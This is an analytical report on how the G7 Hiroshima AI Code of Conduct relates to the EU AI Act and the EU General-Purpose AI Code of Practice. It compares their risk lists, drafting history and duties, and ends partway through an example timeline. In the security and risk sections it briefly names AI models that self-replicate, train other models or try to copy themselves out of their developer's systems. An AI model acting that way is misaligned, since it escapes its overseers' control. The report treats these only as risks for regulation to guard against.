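# The G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct, the EU AI Act and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice

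## What the three documents are and how the Commission linked them in 2023

The Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems (the G7 Code) lists eleven voluntary actions for developers of the most capable AI. The leaders of the G7 countries and the European Union agreed to it on 30 October 2023. The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the EU's binding law on artificial intelligence. One chapter covers general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and which other companies can build into many products. Companies may sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the EU Code), published on 10 July 2025, to show how they comply with that chapter.

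The European Commission, the EU's executive, helped negotiate the G7 Code, proposed the AI Act in 2021 and published the EU Code. In 2023, while the Act was still being negotiated, senior Commission officials presented a voluntary international code as something companies could follow in the meantime. One press report called that code a "bridge". The word can mean several things, and the statements from that year support some of those meanings much better than others.

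### The G7 Code

The G7 consists of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the EU also takes part. The G7 set up the Hiroshima AI Process at its summit in Japan on 19 May 2023. That October, Kishida Fumio, then Japan's prime minister, said that he had proposed the process and that the leaders had told their ministers to deliver results within the year. He also said that a code for developers of advanced systems was urgent. His speech is in *IGF 2023* (2023), the transcript of the United Nations' annual Internet Governance Forum, held that year in Kyoto.

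The negotiators first wrote eleven Guiding Principles, then built the G7 Code on them, adding practical detail for developers. Both belong to a wider package. The European Commission's *G7 Leaders' Statement on the Hiroshima AI Process* (2023) lists the other two parts as an analysis of the risks and opportunities of generative AI and a set of cooperation projects.

In the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, the leaders call on organisations to:

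1. identify, evaluate and mitigate risks across the AI lifecycle, with internal and independent external testing;
2. find and mitigate vulnerabilities, incidents and misuse after deployment;
3. report publicly on systems' capabilities, limitations and appropriate and inappropriate uses;
4. share information and report incidents among developers, governments, civil society and academia;
5. develop, implement and disclose policies for AI governance and risk management;
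6. invest in physical security, cybersecurity and safeguards against insider threats;
7. deploy ways of identifying AI-generated content, such as watermarks, where technically feasible;
8. prioritise research and investment to reduce societal, safety and security risks;
9. prioritise AI that addresses the world's greatest challenges, such as climate, health and education;
10. advance international technical standards;
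11. manage the quality of input data and protect personal data and intellectual property.

The G7 Code covers "the most advanced AI systems", including foundation models and generative AI. The G7 set no numerical threshold for that phrase, so each developer has to judge whether its systems are covered. Companies, universities, public bodies and civil society groups may endorse the text.

The G7 leaders described the list of actions as a "living document" that they would review and update. They also accepted that each jurisdiction might implement the actions in its own way, which left room for the EU to legislate while others relied on voluntary measures. Foo (2023), reporting for Reuters on the eve of the agreement, contrasted the EU's "hard-hitting" Act with the lighter approach of Japan and the United States.

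### The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its provisions start to apply in stages. Its rules for general-purpose models have two tiers, both of which apply to providers. A provider is a company or body that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market. Article 53 gives every provider duties that mainly concern documentation, transparency and copyright. Article 55 adds risk assessment and security duties for providers of models with systemic risk, which is a large-scale risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models.

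The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk, and so belongs in the upper tier, if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the elementary calculations a computer performs. The provider can argue that a model above this threshold does not belong in the upper tier, and the Commission can also place a model there that falls below the threshold.

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The Commission could not enforce them until its powers to do so took effect on 2 August 2026, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to make models they placed on the market before 2 August 2025 comply.

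A law of July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), changed many dates in the Act but not the timetable for general-purpose models. Known as the "Digital Omnibus on AI", it postponed the main rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or built into medical devices, to December 2027 and August 2028. The full list of amendments, in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), includes no change to Articles 51 to 55, which contain the two tiers and their duties. It also includes no change to Article 101 on fines for model providers, the 2027 deadline for older models or the 2025 starting date. A law firm's summary, Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), also lists no change to the duties of model providers. The amendments did change the procedure for codes of practice,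 which affects the standing of the EU Code.

### The EU Code and the three routes to compliance

Articles 53 and 55 of the AI Act state duties in general terms, and the EU Code spells out how a provider can meet them. Thirteen independent experts drafted the Code in a process organised by the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. More than a thousand companies, researchers, rightsholders and civil society groups had the chance to comment. The Act set a deadline of 2 May 2025 for the text, but the Commission published it on 10 July, about three weeks before the duties began to apply.

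The Code of Practice has three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters apply to all providers of general-purpose models, and the safety and security chapter applies only to providers of models with systemic risk. Each chapter is divided into commitments, and each commitment into measures. Commitment 8 of the safety and security chapter, on who in a company is responsible for systemic risk, has three measures. The first requires a provider to allocate four responsibilities: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Under the corresponding action 5 of the G7 Code, companies should have "accountability and governance processes" but decide for themselves how to divide the roles. Commitment 8 still needed explaining despite its greater detail, and the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) is a report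 devoted to interpreting it.

(The "GPAI" in that title stands for general-purpose AI. In G7 texts the same letters mean the Global Partnership on AI, an international body.)

Signing the EU Code is one of three ways for a provider to show that it complies. The European Commission's *Article 53* page gives them for all general-purpose models, and Article 55(2), in the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the Act, repeats them for models with systemic risk:

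- **Harmonised standard.** A provider that follows a European harmonised standard, a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, gains a presumption of conformity for the duties the standard covers.
- **Approved code.** Until such a standard exists, a provider may rely on an approved code of practice to demonstrate compliance.
- **Other adequate means.** A provider that uses neither must show the Commission that it complies in some other adequate way, and the Commission assesses the evidence.

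The EU Code does not give those who follow it a presumption of conformity. Under that legal rule, anyone who follows a recognised standard is treated as complying with the law unless the regulator shows otherwise. Recital 41 of the 2026 amending law states that codes of practice have "limited legal effect" and "do not grant a presumption of conformity".

They gave this as the reason for removing the Commission's power to approve a code by implementing act, a formal legal measure. Under the new Article 56(6), the Commission assesses whether a code covers the obligations in Articles 53 and 55 and publishes its view of the code's adequacy. The legislators did not amend the articles on compliance, which still use the word "approved", but recital 41 states that providers should be able to rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate. The Commission had assessed the EU Code as adequate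 on 1 August 2025, the day before the duties began to apply.

### What the Commission meant by a bridge

None of these EU arrangements existed when the idea of an interim code took hold. On 31 May 2023 Margrethe Vestager, the Commission's executive vice-president for digital policy, spoke to journalists in Luleå, Sweden, where she was attending a meeting of the EU-US Trade and Technology Council. She said the AI Act would take effect in two and a half to three years at best, which was "obviously way too late", and that Europe and the United States should meanwhile push the industry to adopt a voluntary code (Blenkinsop, *EU tech chief calls for voluntary AI code of conduct within months*, Reuters). Her forecast was good, as the duties for general-purpose models began to apply 26 months later and became enforceable after 38.

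Vestager wanted an arrangement that included more than the EU and the US. According to Science|Business' *EU and US hatch transatlantic plan to rein in ChatGPT* (2023), the hope was that the G7 countries and invited partners such as India and Indonesia would reach an agreement, which companies would then sign. Antony Blinken, then US secretary of state, made a similar case at the same meeting, arguing that there is "almost always a gap" between the arrival of a technology and the laws that govern it. The Commission itself later traced its work on the G7 Code, which contains eleven actions, to this meeting.

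In October, Věra Jourová, another Commission vice-president, went to the Kyoto meeting, where she and the Japanese minister Suzuki opened a consultation on the draft code. Foo reported that Jourová had told the forum that a code of conduct was a strong basis for safety and would act as a bridge until regulation was in place. This is Reuters' paraphrase, so the word "bridge" may not be hers. In her statement in EU Reporter's *Vice-President Jourová in Japan to attend the 18th Internet Governance Forum* (2023), she spoke of an urgent need for global standards and did not present the code as temporary.

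The Commission's written texts use "complement" instead of "bridge". *Commission gathers views on G7 Guiding Principles on generative Artificial Intelligence*, a notice inviting comments that same month, says the G7 documents "will complement" the binding rules of the AI Act at a global level. *Commission Welcomes G7 Leaders' Agreement on Guiding Principles* (2023), published on 30 October, repeats the phrase and does not use "bridge". The word "bridge" implies a temporary measure, but a complement can stay in place after the law applies because it reaches developers and countries that the law does not.

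Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, used the same press release to call on developers to "sign and implement this Code of Conduct as soon as possible". The Commission added that the first signatories would be announced "in the near future", but no such announcement appears to have followed. The G7 Code has no signing procedure, only a line about organisations that "may endorse" it. The nearest thing to a public list came in 2025 with the OECD reporting framework, a questionnaire through which organisations publicly report how they apply the G7 Code, though answering it is not the same as signing the Code.

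The 2023 statements best support reading "bridge" as a **stopgap**, a set of practices to follow until the law applies. Vestager argued for this, Reuters attributed the idea to Jourová, and the G7 leaders wrote it into the G7 Code, asking organisations to act "while governments develop more enduring and/or detailed governance and regulatory approaches". For new models on the EU market, the wait lasted 21 months, from October 2023 to August 2025. But the G7 set no end date, so the interim continues in any country that has passed no comparable law. The Commission also had its own stopgap, the AI Pact, a voluntary scheme that invites companies to meet the AI Act's key obligations early. According to the European Commission's *AI Act* page, the Pact is meant to ease the transition to the new law. It fits the bridge metaphor more closely than the G7 Code does, because the Code's actions are not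 the Act's obligations.

The Commission's statements do not support reading the bridge as a **substitute**, with voluntary commitments replacing binding rules. Vestager wanted a code because legislation was slow, but she still wanted the legislation, and the October press release presents the G7 Code as an addition to "legally binding rules". France, Germany and Italy moved towards substitution in a joint paper of November 2023, which favoured codes of conduct for foundation models.

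The remaining possibility is that the G7 Code served as a first draft of the EU texts. No one at the Commission claimed this in 2023. The press release says only that the G7 commitments were "consistent with" the rules then under negotiation, which would also be true of two texts that drew on the same ideas independently. The G7 Code could not have been a first draft of most of the AI Act, because the Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, two and a half years before the G7 reached agreement. But negotiators had not settled the Act's chapter on general-purpose models by October 2023, and work on the EU Code did not begin until 2024, so both could have drawn on the G7 Code's eleven actions.

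## What EU law took from the G7 Code

The clearest trace of the G7 Code in EU law is a list of risks in recital 110 of the AI Act. Recitals are the numbered paragraphs that precede the articles of an EU law and explain the reasons for it. They impose no duties, but regulators and courts use them to interpret the articles. Recital 110 explains what systemic risk means. It states that "international approaches have so far identified" a need to pay attention to eight risks, without naming those approaches. Seven of the eight match the seven risks that developers should consider when testing under action 1 of the G7 Code, in the same order and mostly in the same words.

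### The risk list in recital 110

Two other documents could have supplied that wording. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) sets out voluntary commitments that several AI companies made that July, three months before the G7 Code. It has a similar list of risks for red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. Governments and the EU signed the Bletchley Declaration at the UK's AI Safety Summit on 1 November 2023, two days after the G7 Code. The table compares the White House and G7 lists with the text on the European Commission's *Recital 110* page.

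| Risk | White House, July 2023 | G7 Code, October 2023 | Recital 110 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse and control | No item | No item | "potential intentional misuse or unintended issues of control" |
| Weapons | Biological, chemical and radiological; "design, acquisition, or use" | Adds nuclear risks and non-state actors; "design acquisition, or use" | Keeps nuclear risks, omits non-state actors; "design acquisition, or use" |
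| Cyber | Vulnerability discovery, exploitation, operational use; a note on defensive uses | Same, with the word "offensive" | Same as the G7 Code, without the note |
| Tool use | Control of physical systems | Adds "interfere with critical infrastructure" | Same as the G7 Code |
| Self-replication | Models that copy themselves | Adds "training other models" | Same as the G7 Code |
| Bias | Bias and discrimination as societal risks | Adds risks to individuals and communities, and breaches of law | Keeps individuals and communities, omits breaches of law |
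| Disinformation and privacy | No item | Threats to democratic values and human rights | Same as the G7 Code, reordered |
| Chain reaction | No item | "an entire city, an entire domain activity or an entire community" | Identical |

Much of the recital was already in the White House list, including the phrases about lower barriers to entry for weapons, vulnerability discovery and models that "self-replicate". The G7 negotiators evidently worked from that list, and the White House had promised in the same document to pursue an international code of conduct with its allies. Those phrases alone would not show that the EU took anything from the G7, because EU legislators could have copied them directly from the White House list.

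The G7's additions to the White House list are better evidence of borrowing. Nuclear risks, interference with critical infrastructure, models that train other models, the whole item on disinformation and the chain reaction all appear in the G7 Code and the recital but not in the original. Both later texts use the odd phrase "an entire domain activity", which two groups of drafters would hardly have written independently. They also share a mistake, since both omit the comma after "design" in the White House's "design, acquisition, or use".

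The recital also shows signs of hurried editing. The G7 Code refers to AI lowering barriers to entry "including for non-state actors, for weapons development". The recital has "including for weapons development", which seems odd unless someone cut the non-state actors from the longer phrase. In the cyber item, someone reordered the sentence and dropped a "which", leaving "the ways in vulnerability discovery". Some edits had a legal purpose. The legislators removed the word "system" wherever the G7 list had used it for AI, because this chapter of the Act deals with models, while the G7 Code deals with AI systems.

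The first item in the recital comes from a different source, the Bletchley Declaration. Digital Watch's copy, *The Bletchley declaration on AI safety*, contains the full phrase "potential intentional misuse or unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The recital's plural, "international approaches", was therefore accurate. The Declaration may also have influenced Article 3(64) of the Act. The Declaration describes frontier models as those that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". The article defines high-impact capabilities, the test for the Act's upper tier, as ones that "match or exceed" those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. This overlap is short, so it is weaker evidence than the long run of shared text in the recital.

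The rest of recital 110 has no counterpart in the G7 list. The legislators opened with their own examples of systemic risk, including major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, harm to economic security and the spread of illegal or false content. They added that the risks grow with a model's capabilities and reach, and also depend on its autonomy, its access to tools, how a company releases it and how easy its guardrails are to remove.

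The shared wording makes it almost certain that one text copied the other, and the recital's reference to international approaches shows that the EU copied from the G7. Some of the borrowed ideas and wording may still have come from European officials, since the European Commission said in October 2023 that the EU had "jointly developed" the principles behind the G7 Code with the other members. The shared wording also doesn't show that the Act's duties came from the G7. Article 55 requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks, and the borrowed list only helps to explain what those risks are.

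### From the recital to the EU Code

The list in recital 110 mattered more in practice once experts began to write the EU Code. The safety and security chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) cites the recital as legal text for Commitment 1, on a company's overall safety framework, and Commitment 2, on identifying systemic risks. Under Measure 2.1, part of Commitment 2, signatories list risks that their model might pose, drawing on broad types such as risks to public health or fundamental rights, and decide which are systemic. They must also include four "specified systemic risks" from Appendix 1.4, regardless of which risks they identify themselves. The experts wrote that they had chosen these four "taking into account international approaches", and cited recital 110.

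The four are:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks;
- loss of control;
- cyber offence;
- harmful manipulation.

The weapons and cyber items changed little, and phrases from the 2023 White House list, such as "barriers to entry" and "operational use", are still recognisable in them. Self-replication, previously a separate item, became one of several possible causes of loss of control, along with misalignment with human intent. The experts also placed the G7's concern about models that train other models under loss of control, worded as "autonomously creating or improving AI models".

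The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice keeps disinformation only in part. It defines harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions. A model that merely produces false content does not meet that definition. False content appears instead among the examples that signatories draw on when they compile their own list of risks, as do discrimination and privacy. The experts moved tool use and control of physical systems to a list of capabilities that can give rise to systemic risk. They turned the chain reaction into a characteristic, "compounding or cascading", that signatories consider when they analyse a risk, and dropped the reference to an "entire city".

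A company must consider each item outside Appendix 1.4 but may conclude that it is not a systemic risk for its model. The G7 Code does not divide its seven risks this way, although developers only need to attend to them "as appropriate".

The drafts show when the EU list of systemic risks narrowed. The chronology in *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice* dates the three drafts to 14 November 2024, 19 December 2024 and 11 March 2025. The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) listed six risks, including the use of models to automate AI research and large-scale discrimination against "individuals, communities, or societies", a phrase that follows the recital. The Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed five because the experts had merged automated research into loss of human oversight, and it still included discrimination.

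The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) removed discrimination from its list of risks, the only one of the second draft's five to be removed. The experts explained that they had focused the list on risks specific to the most capable models. They called some of the omitted risks serious but thought that other parts of the AI Act, or other EU laws such as the General Data Protection Regulation and the Digital Services Act, dealt with them better. They did not mention discrimination by name in that explanation.

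Article 3(65) of the AI Act limits systemic risk to risks specific to high-impact capabilities. Discrimination is not specific to those capabilities, because much weaker models can also discriminate. The G7 had no such definition to satisfy, and could not rely on existing EU law to cover risks outside it.

### The instruction to consider international approaches

The experts had a legal reason to look outside the EU. Under Article 56(1), in the copy at ai-act-law.eu, the AI Office must encourage and facilitate codes of practice "taking into account international approaches". The European Commission's *Recital 116* page uses the same phrase and also applies it to the review and adaptation of codes. Neither provision mentions the G7, and the AI Office could meet the requirement by considering the G7 Code and then setting it aside.

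In the first draft, the experts acknowledged the instruction and gave as examples the standards or metrics of AI safety institutes and standard-setting organisations. The G7 Code first appeared in the European Commission's second draft, where the experts explained how they had chosen their systemic risks. One consideration, which they called "coverage", was whether major international frameworks sufficiently recognised a risk. They gave four examples, starting with the G7 Code, followed by the interim international scientific report on AI safety, a United Nations advisory body's interim report and an OECD paper on future AI risks. Among other tests, the experts also asked whether harm could spread quickly or be irreversible, and whether a model provider was in a position to assess it.

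The reference lasted less than three months. In the European Commission's third draft, the experts deleted the practical considerations, including coverage, saying that these "may be subject to change" and might depend on a signatory's circumstances. They kept the general principle of alignment with international approaches.

In the final safety and security chapter, Samwald and colleagues do not name the G7 Code in the objectives, the recitals, the commitment on identifying risks or the appendix on systemic risks, where a reference would be most natural. They do name the International Network of AI Safety Institutes as a possible source of relevant information. The chairs' statement in the Future of Life Institute's online copy, *Safety & Security Chapter*, does not mention the G7 Code either. By then the chairs were considering how their own chapter might influence international standards,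 and described it as a possible "starting point for global standards".

This record shows that the experts used the G7 Code as a reference in December 2024, but it is harder to tell how much difference the Code made. The first draft already listed weapons, cyber attacks and loss of control before the experts published the coverage test, and that test also used three other documents. The later deletion is weak evidence against the Code's influence, because the experts kept four of the five risks they had chosen while the test was in place.

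### What members of the European Parliament said

*Advancing the Hiroshima AI Process Code of Conduct* (2024), by the Washington research institute CSIS, reports that members of the European Parliament involved in drafting the Act said the G7 Code had "directly inspired" some sections. The Japanese government, which had launched the Hiroshima process, funded the report. CSIS did not name the members or say how many it had spoken to.

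CSIS gave one example, but got several details wrong. It cited the instruction on codes of practice as Article 52, a provisional number. In the final Act the instruction is in Article 56(1), and Article 52 covers how providers notify the Commission of their most capable models. CSIS also expanded "GPAI" as Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, though in the Act it means general-purpose AI, and described the 10^25 threshold as operations per second, though it is the total number of operations used in training. The G7 Code has no threshold, so the Act cannot have taken its threshold from there. The example supports only the weaker claim that the legislators left room for the G7 Code when they referred to "international approaches".

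The testimony is still useful because it fits the wording of recital 110, which CSIS did not discuss. On its own it would be weak evidence, because it comes from anonymous politicians speaking to an institute whose funder had an interest in the answer, and because "inspired" can mean anything from copied text to general encouragement.

The members also told CSIS that the G7 Code was the best available starting point for the EU's own code of practice. They wanted the G7 to develop it until it met EU requirements, so that companies that followed it would have a "presumption of conformity". CSIS supported the idea, partly because it would give the other G7 countries a say in the wording of EU rules. It thought the G7 Code's eleven actions were too vague for developers to implement as they stood, and estimated that the G7 had about 11 months, until February 2025, to make them specific enough.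 It recommended a second ministerial meeting in late 2024, consultation with companies and a monitoring system run through the OECD.

Only the last of these had a visible result, the OECD reporting framework, which sets no standard for organisations to meet. Meanwhile, the EU began work on its own code in October 2024, and the experts organised it around Articles 53 and 55 of the AI Act, not the G7 Code's eleven actions. The members had asked for the G7 Code to carry a presumption of conformity, but the EU did not give that status to the G7 Code or, later, to its own.

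### The G7 Code as an argument against binding rules

On 18 November 2023, less than three weeks after the leaders agreed the G7 Code, France, Germany and Italy circulated an informal paper to influence the last weeks of negotiation on the Act. The paper, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act*, accepts that the EU should regulate AI systems but opposes "un-tested norms" for foundation models, the large models on which companies build such systems. It instead proposes "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", which could follow the G7 principles.

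Their main argument was that the risks lie in how people apply AI, so the law should regulate applications rather than the underlying technology. They also wanted European developers to be able to compete. The mandatory part of the scheme was a model card, which would describe a model's capabilities and limits, with details such as its intended use, the results of bias studies and its red-teaming. A governance body could check the cards, and the authority would make suspected violations public. There would be no sanctions at first, but the EU could introduce them later if developers repeatedly broke the code and failed to correct the problem, and only after an impact assessment. The paper also opposed a two-tier approach to foundation models.

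The worry about untested rules had some basis. The White House commitments of that summer had described safety evaluation and red-teaming as "an open area of scientific inquiry", and legislators were proposing to make such tests compulsory. But the appeal to the G7 was hard to reconcile with the claim that risk lies in applications. The G7 list included models that copy themselves or train other models, and such a model is dangerous whatever product a company builds on it. The G7 leaders had also presented their code as guidance to follow while governments developed more lasting rules, and the Act was the most advanced attempt at such rules.

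Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* reported that Parliament wanted rules on foundation models in the final text of the law, and that the paper made a compromise based on graduated duties look less likely. Three days before the paper circulated, Brando Benifei, one of the two members leading Parliament's negotiations, had said of the possibility of leaving the issue to a future AI body and to implementing acts that "delegating is not the desired scenario".

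In December 2023 the negotiators gave Parliament most of what it wanted. They agreed on binding rules for general-purpose models, in the two tiers that the three governments had opposed. Providers in the upper tier must evaluate their models, mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. Some of the final arrangements resemble the paper's proposals. Providers must document their models, except for models without systemic risk released under a qualifying free and open-source licence. Codes of practice help providers to comply, and the Commission's enforcement powers started a year after the duties did. The resemblance does not show that the paper produced these arrangements. Parliament's position of June 2023, for example, had already included documentation duties for foundation models.

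## Where the duties match and where they differ

The AI Act rules that negotiators agreed in December 2023 cover many of the same subjects as the G7 Code's eleven actions, but they apply to a different set of models, and much of the information they require goes to different people.

### Which models and companies are covered

The G7 Code applies to "the most advanced AI systems", so the systems it covers change as the technology advances. A system that was among the most advanced in 2023 may be ordinary by 2026. The G7 asked developers to apply the Code's actions from design through use, and set no condition about where they sell the system.

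The AI Act covers many more models, but only if a provider places them on the EU market. The definition of a general-purpose AI model reproduced with the EU AI Act's *Article 55* excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before market release.

That definition contains no numerical threshold, so the Commission set one in guidelines. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Training a model with a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns) on a large dataset takes about that much computation. The threshold for systemic risk is a hundred times higher, so Article 53 applies to many models that are not among the most advanced.

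The Commission interprets "placing on the market" to include offering a model through downloads or cloud services, and even using it internally if that use is essential to a service for others or affects the rights of people in the EU. Companies that modify someone else's model usually fall outside these rules, because they become providers only if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Those that do become providers have to document only their own changes.

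The upper tier comes closer to the G7's "most advanced" systems, but its threshold is fixed at 10^25 operations. The experts who wrote the safety and security chapter assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would be in this tier, but warned in their statement in the Future of Life Institute's copy that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years. *From Code to Compliance* (Prović, 2025), a brief for the think tank Interface, reported that about 33 had done so by July 2025. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens more would probably follow within months and that the Commission had not committed to an update. Article 51, in the copy at ai-act-law.eu, obliges the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. Until it does, more and more models that the G7 Code was not written for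 will enter the upper tier, unless their providers persuade the Commission to exempt them.

The Act exempts open-source developers from some duties, while the G7 Code has no exemption for them. If their model is below the upper tier, they do not have to write documentation for the AI Office or for companies building on the model. Developers based outside the EU also do not have to appoint a representative there. These exemptions apply only if the licence lets anyone use, modify and distribute the model, the provider does not monetise it, and the parameters, architecture and usage information are public. The provider must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

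### The eleven actions compared

The commitments and measures in the table are those of the EU Code's safety and security chapter.

| G7 action | AI Act | EU Code | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Assess and reduce risks | Article 55(1)(a) and (b), upper tier | Commitments 1 to 5 | Close counterpart |
| 2. Monitor after release | Article 55(1)(b) and (c), upper tier | Measure 3.5, Commitment 9 | Close counterpart |
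| 3. Report publicly | Article 53(1)(a), (b) and (d) | Transparency chapter, Commitment 7, Measure 10.2 | Mostly for the AI Office and companies building on the model |
| 4. Share information and incident reports | Article 55(1)(c), upper tier | Commitment 9 | Reports go to authorities, not to other developers |
| 5. Adopt risk management policies | Implied by Article 55(1)(b), upper tier | Commitments 1 and 8 | Close counterpart |
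| 6. Invest in security | Article 55(1)(d), upper tier | Commitment 6 | Close counterpart |
| 7. Mark AI-generated content | Article 50(2), on AI systems | None; a separate code of 2026 | Placed elsewhere in the Act |
| 8. Prioritise safety research | None | Encouragement in the recitals | No equivalent duty |
| 9. Address global challenges | None | None | No equivalent duty |
| 10. Advance technical standards | A benefit for following standards | None | No duty to help develop them |
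| 11. Protect data and intellectual property | Article 53(1)(c) and (d) | Copyright chapter | Stricter in the EU on copyright and training data |

### Risk assessment, monitoring and security

The Act is hardly more specific than the G7 Code on the four duties with close counterparts. Article 55 requires "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for a model and its physical infrastructure. Action 6 of the G7 Code is more detailed, and includes limited access to model weights (the learned parameters that someone could copy to obtain the model) and a programme to detect insider threats. Most of the detail on the EU side comes from the EU Code, which companies may decline to sign.

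Both codes call for outsiders to test models. The G7 code leaves the choice of testers to developers. The EU Code requires a company to use outside evaluators for each systemic risk unless its model is no riskier than one already assessed, or it has searched and found nobody qualified. If it found nobody, it must treat the missing evaluation as extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. The evaluators must not depend on the company financially or operationally. The Code describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations.

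The G7 encourages developers to let users and third parties report flaws after release, for example by offering bounties. Under Measure 3.5 of the Code of Practice, signatories also give independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model and to the version with the fewest safeguards. This access includes chains of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before its answer, where they are available. Signatories may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally may not delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days.

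Risk management under action 5 of the Hiroshima Code includes policies, regular updates and staff training. In the EU Code, the policy is a document called the Safety and Security Framework, whose prescribed contents include an estimate of when the company's models will reach the next level of risk. The EU Code also describes a division of roles that is presumed to satisfy Measure 8.1, in which the executive who monitors risk must not also run research or product development.

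The Code of Practice's security rules go furthest beyond the G7 text. Each signatory chooses which attackers it intends to keep out, but must include insiders and outside groups with no state backing. The Code defines such a group as comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. Insiders include AI models that try to copy themselves out of the company's systems. A signatory can replace the listed safeguards, such as encryption of stored weights, with others that achieve the same objective. The commitment does not apply to a model less capable than one anyone can download.

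### Who receives the information

Under action 3, developers should publish a transparency report for every significant new release. It should cover the safety evaluations, the system's limitations, risks such as bias and threats to privacy, and the results of red-teaming.

The main documents required by the AI Act are not public. The European Commission's text of Article 53 requires a provider to keep technical documentation that the AI Office and national authorities can request, and to give separate documentation to companies that want to build on the model. The technical documentation covers the model's design, training, data, computing resources and energy consumption. The EU Code includes a standard form for this information, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information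 on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

The public is entitled to much less. Every provider must publish a summary of the content it used for training, using a template from the AI Office. Signatories with upper-tier models also publish summaries of their framework and of the Model Report, the risk report they write for each model, but only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. They may remove commercially sensitive details from these summaries.

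Companies send the full Model Report to the AI Office. It explains why the company considers the risks acceptable, gives at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and outlines the company's plans for developing the model over the next six months. Regulators therefore learn more under the EU Code, but journalists and academics would learn more from a company that followed action 3 in full.

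Action 4 also calls for sharing information with more groups than its EU counterpart does. The G7 wants developers to share evaluation reports and information about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards with industry, governments, civil society and academia. Article 55 requires reports only on serious incidents and possible corrective measures, and only to the AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities. In the EU Code's recitals, signatories recognise the advantages of sharing evaluation methods, but no measure requires them to warn a competitor about a newly discovered danger.

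### Copyright, training data and AI-generated content

Action 11 contains some of the mildest wording in the G7 Code. Organisations "are encouraged" to manage data quality and to adopt safeguards for privacy and intellectual property, including copyright-protected content. Article 53 requires every provider to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including by using state-of-the-art technology to identify and respect reservations of rights, by which copyright holders opt out of having their works mined for data. The copyright chapter of the EU Code adds five measures on matters such as web crawling and the risk that a model's output infringes copyright. Prović points out that following the chapter does not guarantee compliance with copyright law, which is for the courts to decide.

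The G7 Code is broader on data in other respects. Action 11 includes measures against harmful bias and tests to ensure that systems do not reveal confidential data. Article 53 has no direct equivalent, although it requires providers to document where their data came from and how they selected it. Personal data protection falls mainly under the General Data Protection Regulation.

The AI Act requires AI-generated content to be marked, as action 7 recommends, but the duty falls on providers of AI systems, not on providers of the underlying models. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* sets out the rules. Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must add machine-readable marks so that others can detect that the content is artificial. Providers must also make sure people know when they are interacting with AI, unless this is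 obvious. Organisations that use such systems professionally must label deepfakes, as well as AI-written text on matters of public interest if no human has reviewed it.

Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026, and systems already on the market had until 2 December to start marking their output. Article 50 has its own voluntary code, the Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content. *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Munch, 2026) reports that independent experts drafted the code and that the Commission published it on 10 June 2026. A company that develops a model and runs a chatbot on it needs to consider both EU codes. A company that only supplies the model has no marking duty under Article 50.

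### Research, global challenges and standards

Actions 8 to 10 concern how developers spend their money and effort, which the AI Act does not regulate for model providers. No article requires them to fund safety research or to work on climate, health or education. The closest match to action 8 in the EU Code is a recital in which signatories recognise that the Safety and Security chapter should encourage them to advance the state of the art in safety. Many of the Code's measures require state-of-the-art methods, which may lead companies to do some research, but they could also use methods that others have developed.

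The G7 Code of Conduct encourages developers to help write technical standards as well as use them. The AI Act provides an incentive only for using them, which gives developers a presumption of conformity with the legal requirements those standards cover.

### A new model above the threshold

The example of a single model shows the difference in detail. Suppose a company learns on 1 March 2027 that a training run will exceed 10^25 operations. It has signed the EU Code, follows the G7 Code and plans to release the model in the EU on 1 June. The dates below assume that the company takes each step on the last day the EU rules allow.

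| Date | EU rules | G7 Code |
|---|---|---|
| 15 March 2027 | Notify the Commission | No notification |
| 12 April | Confirm the framework | Have a risk management policy; no date |
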